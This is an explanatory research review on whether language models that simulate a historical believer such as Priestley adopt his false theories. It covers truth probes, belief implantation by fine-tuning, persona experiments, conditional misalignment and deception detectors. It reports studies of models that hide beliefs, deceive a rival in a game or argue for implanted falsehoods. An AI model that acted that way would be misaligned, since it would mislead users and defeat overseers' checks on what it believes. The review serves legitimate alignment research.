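The more worrying leaks happen when a new conversation resembles the training. O'Brien and colleagues found that prompts similar to the training prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model seemed well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when questions had an educational framing. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts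 Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the activations they produce are more similar to those of the training prompt.

The research on quarantine concerns conduct, and false beliefs may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a student who asks for help with homework would get modern chemistry, while one who mentions that she is writing an essay about the 1770s might get Priestley's account of rust, stated as fact. Neither student asked the model to play Priestley, so the second answer would count as adoption, though only in some contexts. A test that used only ordinary homework questions would miss it.

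### Why a believer would simulate badly

An opposing argument is that adopting Priestley's chemistry would make a model worse at simulating him. When Priestley does an experiment, a simulator has to work out both what happens in the flask and how he interprets it. Phlogiston theory helps only with the second, because the contents of the flask behave as modern chemistry predicts.

Priestley's attempt to turn water into air illustrates this. The air was leaking in through his clay retorts, which he thought impossible. A model that had fully adopted his opinions would have no reason to make a glass retort behave differently from a clay one, so its simulated Priestley would never be disconcerted. If a user suggested trying glazed porcelain, a good simulator would work out that little air could get in and that the result would baffle Priestley. To do this, it has to know that air can pass through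 clay, which he did not.

Slocum and colleagues found that training a model to believe in an inverse-cube law of gravity also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A model that believed in phlogiston as thoroughly might describe experiments that turn out as the theory predicts. Its simulated Priestley would then meet few surprises, although the real Priestley reported many in his books.

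The argument doesn't apply to every simulation. If a tester describes the results herself and asks only for Priestley's reaction, the model doesn't need to predict what happens in the flask. Partial adoption might also do little damage. Slocum and colleagues' model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text. A model could be similarly inconsistent about phlogiston, correctly describing what happens in the flask while giving a student the wrong explanation.

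When the persona has to run his own experiments, though, it is hard to accept both arguments. If a faithful simulation required full adoption, and full adoption spoiled the simulation, nobody could produce one. Anyone who thinks a model could simulate such a persona faithfully, much as a crime novelist writes a baffled detective, has to reject one of the four premises.

### The weakest premise

The argument wrongly assumes that using a claim, or training on it, must change what the model treats as true outside the role. A prompt doesn't change what the model treats as true in a fresh conversation. Fine-tuning often does, but Penman's edited training and Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend each prevented most or all of that change. The argument's other three premises are stronger, but they apply only to personas that go beyond the historical record, and the evidence for shared machinery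 comes from a few conversations about consciousness and chakras.

A defender could still make a narrower claim, that a model will adopt a theory if fine-tuning has to teach it to reason with that theory in new cases. None of these studies rules this out. To test it, researchers could fine-tune a model on Priestley's reasoning under a prompt that gives his name and the date but doesn't mention phlogiston. They would first have to check that training had improved the model's answers to new cases in the role, such as the powder without nitre, because a model that hadn't learned to reason with the theory wouldn't test the claim. Then they could ask it about rust and smelting in fresh conversations, some plain and some in an eighteenth-century style. If every model that improved as Priestley also moved towards his errors outside the role, and those that improved most moved furthest, the narrower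 claim would be hard to deny. A single model that became much better at playing Priestley but still gave the modern answer in all of those conversations would refute it.

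## Measuring what a model treats as true

A model trained to play Priestley may give the modern answer about rust in a fresh conversation and still treat some of his other claims as true. It may also give his answer only because it is repeating a memorised phrase. Researchers have tried to address both problems by examining a model's activations and by asking questions that can't be answered by repeating a phrase.

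### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. To build one, researchers start with statements whose truth nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with true sentences of the same form. They fed each sentence to a model and recorded the activations at its end, at one stage of the computation. This gives a long list of numbers, *h*, for each sentence. A typical probe then computes

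p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the corresponding weight in *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. The function σ turns the total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones, while the language model stays the same.

Suppose *h* had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence with activations (1.5, 0.5) would get a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p = 0.88, and the probe would classify it as true. A sentence with activations (0.2, 0.9) would get −1, so p = 0.27, and the probe would classify it as false. Researchers often call *w* a "truth direction" because the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher p is.

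A probe trained only on sentences about numbers might have learned a pattern specific to numbers, so the next step is to test it on another topic. In the two larger models that Marks and Tegmark studied, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The raw total, w·h + b, is hard to compare between models or even between conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues note that the formatting of a chat is enough to shift it. They therefore rescale each model's scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1:

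calibrated score = (raw score − false average) / (true average − false average).

Suppose that before any training the false statements average −4, the true ones average 4, and "iron gives up some of its own material when it rusts" scores −2. The sentence's calibrated score is (−2 + 4)/8 = 0.25. After the model learns to play Priestley, the sentence scores 0. If the false average has also risen to −2 and the true average to 6, the calibrated score is (0 + 2)/8, which is still 0.25, because all three numbers rose by 2 and the sentence is no closer to the true statements than before. If the two averages had stayed where they were, the calibrated score would have doubled to 0.5.

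A probe score of 0.5 may mean that the probe works poorly on that kind of sentence, not that the model half believes the claim. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes probes with a third category for statements that a model has too little support to accept or reject. This category might suit sentences about phlogiston if Kuhn was right that they are no longer candidates for truth or falsehood.

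### Truth, or something that goes with it

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier kind of probe and tested it on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training. It labelled 83% of the statements correctly. Its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53%. The probe seems to have detected something that correlated with truth only in sentences without a "not".

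More varied training data might fix that, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that better data can't fully solve. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. A probe would score just as well if it instead detected that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, that it is either true or asserted in textbooks, or that some particular person believes it.

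One way to avoid labels is to look for a direction that gives each statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as probabilities of truth should. But the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1, so this condition doesn't single out truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds "true at world w" to the properties that coherence can't rule out. Priestley's theory was coherent enough to reason with, so a method that looked only for coherence might find "true according to Priestley" instead of "true".

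Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that an accurate probe necessarily detects the model's own opinion. They imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they are not what his uncle thinks.

Marks and Tegmark's experiments answer some of these objections. They found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites did better on new material, and that a truth probe does not necessarily measure how likely a sentence is to appear in print. Their model gave France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated sentences about cities and −0.89 across those about Spanish words. Probes they trained to detect likely text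 did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used the truth direction their probe found by adding it to a false statement's activations and checking whether the model then labelled the statement true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was about real truths. The best direction for the 13-billion-parameter model, which ran from the average false statement to the average true one, scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction that logistic regression found from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, so a probe can classify statements well and still miss most of what the model uses. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text also had a surprisingly large effect, which they could not explain.

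Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a belief-like representation to be accurate and coherent, to work the same way across subjects, and to affect what the model does. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against these four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found strong accuracy, moderate coherence and reliable effects on behaviour. Training on diverse data also produced directions that worked across subjects. These results are fairly good evidence that large models represent something like truth. They don't rule out the possibility that the models represent what is commonly believed instead, and Marks and Tegmark admit that their uncontroversial statements can't rule it out either.

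### Why an outdated theory is a hard case

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false, sounds false, and is rarely printed as fact. "Metals contain phlogiston" is also false by modern standards, but it sounds reasonable to people who don't remember their chemistry, and generations of chemists printed it as true, so it belongs to the group "true or asserted in textbooks".

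Comparing scores before and after training removes part of the problem, because any plausibility a claim already had affects both scores. But fine-tuning on Priestley's answers makes sentences about phlogiston more familiar to the model, so a probe that partly measures familiarity would show a rise in belief where there was none. A researcher could check for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on text that repeats the same sentences and refutes each one. If the scores rose just as much, the probe would be measuring familiarity.

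Period wording may also make probes less reliable. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes separated true from false statements as the wording became less like a model's training text. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in ordinary English. It fell when they added typing errors, translated the statements, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, even though they trained new probes on the altered text. A tester who probed Priestley's own sentences might get a middling score only because few people now write like that. Probing the same claims in plain modern English would be safer, if the rewording keeps their meaning.

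### What answer is expected

In most conversations, the true answer is also the answer a model should give, but not when someone asks it to play Priestley. A probe trained on ordinary conversations may therefore have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues saw this in their "opposite day" test, where their first truth direction reversed as soon as the model had to answer wrongly.

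In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied the problem with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with allies, then applied it to a Gemma model that always deceived rivals. The AUC was 0.006, meaning the probe ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true number, although the second probe may only have recovered a copy of it from the prompt.

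When a model simulates Priestley, a probe trained only on ordinary statements might measure what he should say instead of what the model treats as true. Including role-play in the probe's training data would help, as long as the statements there are still labeled by whether they are true.

Jayabahu found that training a new probe for each condition can also change the results when the model's weights stay the same. For one wording of the prompt, a new probe and an older one were both perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986. Sturgeon and colleagues train a new probe for each fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change the truth direction. They report that the new directions for their historical personas stayed close to the original one, which makes this problem less of a worry.

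The rest of the conversation can also affect a probe's score for a statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even text with no bearing on the statement's truth could shift the score considerably. A tester should therefore use exactly the same neutral context before and after training.

The failures also occur outside toy games. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that even finding good test cases is hard, because a prompt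 meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues used probes and behavioural tests to measure what they call *belief depth*. A model that deeply believes a claim uses it in related tasks (*generality*), maintains it under scrutiny and argument (*robustness*), and represents it internally similarly to things it really knows.

The researchers tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. They then compared three ways of implanting it. The first was a prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20 that Claude had written. The second was AlphaEdit, a technique that edits the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from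 350°F to 450°F. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The facts had four levels of plausibility. The table gives an example of each and shows how well beliefs from the synthetic documents held up. The last column refers to a strict probe that tests for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths.

| Grade | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
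|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held firm | Missed them all |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held firm | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held firm | Caught them |
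| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Caught them |

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would use an implanted fact in tasks that never mentioned it. For the fact about cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models that had learned a fact from a prompt or documents used it in most tasks of this kind, though less often when the fact was blatantly false. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one detail and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

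Training on many paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but much less well when the model had to reason from it. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of similar answers about candles might likewise learn to say that phlogiston escapes without applying the idea to a blast furnace.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". They also had it criticise a text containing the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Beliefs that came from documents usually survived, unlike those from a prompt, and the model sometimes tried to persuade Claude that the false fact was true. Reasoning for longer and looking for contradictions made hardly any difference to the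 implanted beliefs of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model.

Slocum and colleagues also told an unaltered model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did so convincingly, but often went back to the truth when they asked it to scrutinise its answers. Asking for such scrutiny therefore seems a good way to tell pretence from a deeper belief.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, then tested it on pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the truth. After a model was trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false, except when the implanted fact was blatantly false. A prompt alone had much the same effect.

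A prompted belief is shallow and temporary, but while the prompt is present, a probe can give the same result as it does after deep training. Probing a model while it plays Priestley therefore can't show that it has adopted his chemistry, so the tester has to remove the prompt first.

The strict probe was less likely to classify implanted falsehoods as true. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They searched for a direction that separated true from false on all but one of these topics, then tested it on the topic they had left out. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. It still identified most of the falsehoods.

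The model may still have believed them, because the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probe relied on activations associated with hypothetical scenarios. Perhaps the model stored some implanted facts partly as suppositions. That would be relevant to teaching a model phlogiston theory without making it believe the theory, but the evidence is slight.

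Sutradhar and Roger got a different result when they counted words for falsehood in a model's activations. In models trained on documents about a false fact, these words were rare for that fact but common for other false facts. By this measure, the models seemed to treat the trained claim as true. Sutradhar and Roger also warn against training a model to do well on a test of belief. When they rewarded a model for using a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt, its belief scores rose, but they trusted those scores less. The same warning would apply to a developer who kept correcting a simulated Priestley until it passed a fixed list of questions about rust.

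### Gravity as an inverse cube

In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Under an inverse cube law, it would be an eighth as strong. This would affect the whole solar system. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes about 12 years to complete an orbit. If the sun's pull were unchanged at the earth's distance but weakened with the cube of distance, a planet orbiting at Jupiter's distance would take about 27 years.

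Slocum and colleagues' model used the cube law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. It had evidently kept Newton's law and could still draw on it when a question invited criticism. A student who asked the model to calculate an orbit would get a wrong answer, possibly with no sign that it was wrong. If the model uses the cube law this way in fresh conversations, it has adopted the law, though not deeply.

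Questions about a theory's most famous claim could miss much of what a model has adopted. Carnot, for example, thought heat was an indestructible fluid, an idea that many textbooks in any model's training data reject. He also claimed that all the heat leaving a steam engine's furnace reaches its condenser, which is equally false but sounds like a technical detail. A model trained to reason as Carnot might reject the fluid when asked about it and still overestimate how much cooling water a power station needs.

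A tester can partly predict which false claims training is most likely to implant. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training predicted fairly well how successfully training would implant it, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of the claim's plausibility were less predictive.

Slocum and colleagues say they implanted isolated facts, not a large, connected system of beliefs like Priestley's. The inverse cube law had no other implanted claims to support it against the thousands of things the model had learned about planets. If Priestley's system were implanted, claims about smelting, breathing and candles would all support a claim about rust. This might make each claim harder to dislodge, since Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a fact better when they agreed closely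 with one another. But every added claim also contradicts more of modern chemistry, so the whole system might be as fragile as the cube law. The paper's results don't settle which effect would be stronger.

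## Experiments on models that play a believer

Slocum and colleagues planted false facts one at a time. In June 2026 Sturgeon and colleagues came closer to simulating Priestley by having models play people from the past. They then measured whether those people's false beliefs had come to look true inside the model. Lampinen and colleagues had found much larger changes in a related experiment in January.

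### Fifteen personas and their mistakes

Ten of the personas in the June study are real people, including Herodotus, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, which the researchers included in case the results depended on one person's unusual life.

For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two sets of 120 statements that are false today, both on the same topics. The persona would have accepted the *era-believed* statements and rejected the *era-false* ones. For Darwin in 1882, "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is era-believed, and "the Sun orbits the Earth" is era-false. For Priestley in 1775, "iron gives up some of its own material when it rusts" would be era-believed, and "a mouse dies sooner in the air from mercury calx than in common air" would be era-false. Training that only made a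 model worse at chemistry should raise the scores of both kinds, while training that moved it towards Priestley's worldview should raise only the era-believed scores.

This comparison depends on Claude's knowledge of history. The instructions for Darwin's era-believed list gave phlogiston as an example of a suitable theory, although chemists had abandoned it before he was born. The instructions also required that Darwin himself would have believed each statement, and another Claude model checked the lists, so the example may not have led to errors.

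The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B these personas in four ways: a prompt, biographical examples in the conversation, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and character training. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment. The misaligned model had no historical persona, so they tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

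Prompting and fine-tuning on in-character answers both worked well for setting up a persona. Llama answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character every time with a prompt, and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. With 32 biographical examples, it did so only about half the time, usually for famous people and never for some obscure ones. These checks show that the model was playing Darwin, but not that it could reason about a new fossil as he would have.

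### How far the truth scores moved

The table shows the main results for Llama after each kind of training. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of a false statement and 1 is the average score of a true one.

| Training | Change in probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
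| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores are less comparable than they look. The +0.05 is how much the scores of era-believed statements rose after fine-tuning on answers. The +0.124 is how much more the scores of era-believed statements rose than those of era-false statements after character training. The +0.28 covers only the falsehoods about atrocities, while the 56% and 82% in the same row cover 13 kinds of statement, including harmless ones such as "K2 is the tallest mountain above sea level".

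The scores also come from different layers, which are the successive stages of a model's computation. The +0.124 comes from layer 30 and the +0.28 from layer 56. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain text and then applied them to text formatted as a chat. At layer 56 a probe could still rank a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The figures from layer 56 are therefore more trustworthy, and they show a larger contrast between the two methods than in the table. At that layer, character training raised era-believed statements by 0.201 more than era-false ones, while the same measure for in-character answers was within 0.04 of zero.

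After Llama was fine-tuned on answers in character as Darwin, statements believed in his era scored 0.43 on a truth probe, about halfway between false and true. Fine-tuning had raised their score by only 0.05, from about 0.38, so claims such as the existence of the aether already scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the training. This fits the worry that a truth probe partly measures how plausible a claim sounds.

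The change may have been small because the training answers contained little outdated science. All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions, which had to suit Thucydides as well as Turing. Examples include whether people can truly change and what smell brings back a memory. A model can learn to answer such questions well without using the aether to explain anything. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that learn to apply an old theory to new cases, where the argument that simulation leads to adoption is strongest.

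A persona prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, perhaps because the extra text shifted the probe's readings. Era-believed statements, which are the persona's own mistakes, fell least. They dropped by 0.91 in the probe's raw units, compared with 1.88 for era-false statements and 1.61 for truths the persona would have known. Their scores therefore rose relative to those of other falsehoods, mainly because the other falsehoods fell further.

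Some of this advantage depended little on which persona the model played. When the researchers used examples instead of a prompt, the advantage was 0.88 with examples from the right person's life, 0.67 with examples from other people's lives, and about 0.33 with encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica. In Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, only examples from the right person's life produced an advantage.

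### Standing by a claim

In the challenge test, the model asserted a claim in character and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended 65% of the true claims the persona would have accepted, 14% of era-believed claims and 0.5% of era-false ones. After character training, the last two figures rose to 62% and 13.5%. With both kinds of training, the models defended the persona's own beliefs far more often than other falsehoods, so they had not simply learned to defend whatever they asserted.

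One model fine-tuned to play Darwin, when challenged about the aether, began "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim as beyond Darwin's competence. Sturgeon and colleagues take such replies as evidence that the model isn't committed to the persona's false beliefs. But the model could also have been staying in character, since the persona prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and such a man would defer to physicists about light. On the other hand, few experts doubted the aether in 1882, so the real Darwin might have asked which experts disagreed.

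This test is harder to apply to Priestley, who kept defending phlogiston after almost every other chemist had given it up. A simulated Priestley who abandoned most of his claims after one mild challenge would be inaccurate, whatever the model treated as true. Some of the difference between 14% and 62% may therefore come from better simulation rather than deeper belief.

The 56% for bad medical advice is also hard to interpret. That model often defended harmless falsehoods about geography too, although their probe scores had barely moved. It defended only 35% of the true statements it had made, so reluctance to back down doesn't alone explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the kinds of falsehood whose probe scores rose most were not reliably the ones the model defended most.

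For the historical personas, the probe and the challenge test agreed a little better. Among statements that people of the era believed, models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended about 27% of those with probe scores one standard deviation above average and about 7% of those with scores one standard deviation below.

### When the truth direction rotates

Researchers can measure how much training has rotated a model's truth direction by fitting a new probe after training and comparing its direction with the original. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. At layer 56 of Llama, it was 0.82 after training on in-character answers, 0.58 after training on bad medical advice and 0.40 after character training.

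If the truth direction has rotated, the original probe may miss a real change. But a refitted probe may show a change that comes only from the refitting, as Jayabahu found in a model whose weights had not changed. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore measured their most important results with both probes.

The effect of bad medical advice is robust. Denials of historical atrocities scored 0.29 higher on a fresh probe and 0.48 higher on the original one. The effect of character training on era-believed statements is less robust. It falls from 0.201 on a fresh probe to about 0.04 on the original in Llama, and from 0.089 to 0.05 in Qwen 3 8B.

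Sturgeon and colleagues think that calibration explains the drop in Llama. When they kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 using the trained model's own scores for ordinary false and true statements, the gap was 0.39. The same movement measures only 0.04 on the original scale, so the trained model must separate ordinary truths and falsehoods much less along that direction, perhaps only a tenth as much as before. The new scale is therefore shorter, and a small movement covers more of it. Every version of the measurement is positive, so character training probably moved the persona's false beliefs towards the truths, but it is still unclear how far.

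The researchers also tested whether the probe was only detecting which claims the persona would endorse. They found the direction that best separated statements people of the era believed from those they considered false, removed it from the activations and measured the gap again. In Llama, 61% of the gap remained, and in Qwen, 78%, so endorsement explains only part of the effect.

Character training also lowered the scores of truths that the persona's contemporaries would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. These scores fell by 0.146 more than the scores of truths the persona accepted. This result does not hold on Llama's original probe, though the models' answers are consistent with it. After character training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and the denial rate rose for all 15 personas.

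Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that bad medical advice partly reshapes a model's worldview, while in-character answers only select a character the model already contains. They may be right, but the rotation they cite is weak evidence for this. They contrast 0.58 for bad advice with 0.97 for in-character answers. The 0.97 comes from layer 30, and the figure is 0.82 at layer 56. Character training also rotated the direction further than bad advice did.

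### Testing with the persona prompt on

When the researchers tested a model fine-tuned or character-trained to be Darwin, they also prompted it to be Darwin, which makes the 37.5 points much less alarming. The sample prompt says that Darwin has no knowledge of DNA or any other science after 1882, so a good simulation of him should deny modern discoveries.

The appendices contain one set of readings taken without the prompt, for models fine-tuned on in-character answers. The average score of 14,400 statements fell from −0.89 before training to −1.24 afterwards, in the original probe's raw units. That average combines true and false statements, so the scores of statements believed in the era could have risen or fallen. The readings also come from layer 30, and there are none for character training. The study measures belief inside the role but does not test whether the model adopts those beliefs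 lastingly.

The model trained on bad medical advice had no persona prompt, so its results are better evidence of a lasting change. Some or all of the +0.124 from character training might disappear if the persona prompt were removed, so the table doesn't establish that character training changes a model's ordinary beliefs almost half as much as bad advice does.

### A conversation about chakras

Lampinen and colleagues changed only the conversation, giving Gemma 3 27B a script to treat as its own earlier replies. For each yes-or-no question, they entered both possible answers and recorded the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one and added up the differences. A positive total means that the probe scored right answers as more factual overall, and a negative total means the opposite.

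After the script in which the model praises chakras and eventually calls itself a god, Gemma's accuracy on chakra questions fell to 0% and the total turned negative, while its general knowledge held up. Its accuracy on questions about what it was, such as whether it was a large language model, fell from 90% to 63.3%. The effect had therefore spread beyond chakras to other questions that a god would answer differently.

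A score of 0% doesn't look like confusion. The questions had about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so a confused model that was guessing would get about half of them right. To get every one wrong, a model needs either a consistent rival view or some way of telling which answer is right and avoiding it, and both fit a model playing a role.

Another script, about whether the model was conscious, reduced accuracy on that subject from 86.4% to 36.4%. When the researchers held a version of this conversation with Gemma itself, adapting the user's messages to its replies, the factuality scores reversed in much the same way.

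Explicit fiction moved the scores far less than the conversations did, even when the story was about a language model called Gemma that becomes conscious.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried ending the chakra role by adding a scripted exchange in which the user says that the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticises them. The total for the chakra questions moved a long way back but stayed below zero, so some of the role's effect outlasted the role-play. A model that briefly continues to explain rust by phlogiston after the user ends the game would be making a similar slip.

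### Why one study found a shift and the other a reversal

In one study, the score for Darwin's false beliefs rose by only a few hundredths of a point, while in the other, the model's beliefs about a whole subject reversed. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can yet say which difference mattered most, but later experiments make some explanations less likely than others.

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Sturgeon and colleagues report how far a group of statements moved on a scale from false to true, while Lampinen and colleagues report whether right answers still score above wrong ones. A small movement can reverse that order. For example, if a right answer scores 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45, it reverses when each moves 0.07 toward the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's stated answers also changed completely.

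The topic seems to matter more. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then applied truth probes trained without any persona. The readings stayed largely the same for uncontroversial facts, but not for disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse. For those claims, the median probability of truth on one probe was 86% without a prompt, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. When the model played a conservative, it still rated many claims that conservatives tend to endorse as untrue, and it rarely denied climate change. Chakras and machine consciousness are more like these disputed topics than most of Darwin's mistakes are. Phlogiston could behave like either the uncontroversial facts or the disputed claims, since nobody disputes it today but it sounds reasonable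 to many people.

The length of the conversation is a weaker explanation. Kozlowski and colleagues got large changes from a single sentence. Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argue about consciousness, and the scores reversed from one message to the next. A longer script may still help to move a model from its usual character to playing a god.

The effect of framing is harder to judge. The stories suggest that open pretence helps preserve a model's ordinary readings, and a prompt describing Charles Darwin makes the pretence fairly plain. In the chakra conversation, nobody says that the model is pretending, and the strange claims appear as the model's own. But the prompt "Respond as an American conservative Republican" assigns a role as plainly as the Darwin prompt, and it changed the readings a great deal.

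Another possibility is that the teams read the activations in different places. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message and read the activations at its end, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer. A model might represent "the aether transmits light" differently when the statement is in the user's message than when it is in the model's answer. However, Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the statements as the model's own words and found no important difference.

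Within the Gemma family, the reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Size doesn't explain the difference between the studies, though, since Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of these Gemma models. The effect also appears outside Gemma. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the reading from a probe fixed at the start of a conversation moved with whichever answer the model kept.

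### A probe that works on a phlogiston chemist

The choice of probe may matter as much as any other factor. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including an astrologer, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a phlogiston chemist. They asked the chemist 117 questions, such as whether burning consumes oxygen from the air instead of releasing phlogiston from the fuel. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly as the default assistant and wrongly in the role.

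The researchers then put each answer separately after the same persona prompt and tested whether a probe ranked the true one higher. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, did so only 61% of the time. Some other published probes did worse than chance. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes partly detected whether an answer followed instructions. The plain-statement probe usually ranked a wrong sum in the required type of brackets above a correct sum in the wrong type.

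Adding training examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer produced a better probe. In Llama, it ranked the true answer higher 97.6% of the time, averaged over the 15 personas. The average was at least 90% in all three models, including Gemma 4 31B from 2026. The probe did worst on fictional personas, such as a wizard from Harry Potter's world, and not on the phlogiston chemist.

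While Llama played these believers, its activations therefore still distinguished the default assistant's answers from the persona's. This supports the view that a prompted role leaves a model's ordinary knowledge in place. A poor score on another probe during role-play may also reflect the probe's weaknesses. Sturgeon and colleagues used a type of probe that did badly in this test, but they compared era-believed with era-false statements, which should cancel some of its errors.

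Lampinen and colleagues' reversal is harder to attribute to a weak probe, because they had also trained their probe on examples that called for wrong answers, and it still reversed after the chakra conversation. Perhaps a long conversation affects the model in a way that a one-line persona and a single question do not. Both teams used Gemma 3 27B, so applying the newer probe to the chakra script could settle this. If the newer probe still ranked the true answers higher, the earlier reversal would look like a change in which answers fit the conversation. If it reversed too, the role would have affected the model's representation of truth more than the one-question tests suggest.

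### Which changes outlast the role

The changes in the prompting experiments were temporary, because the weights stayed the same. Such changes can also be fairly narrow. Models reversed how they treated claims about chakras but not general science, and political personas changed how models treated disputed claims much more than ordinary facts. This roughly suits a user who wants a simulated Priestley, provided that they start a new conversation before asking for real chemistry.

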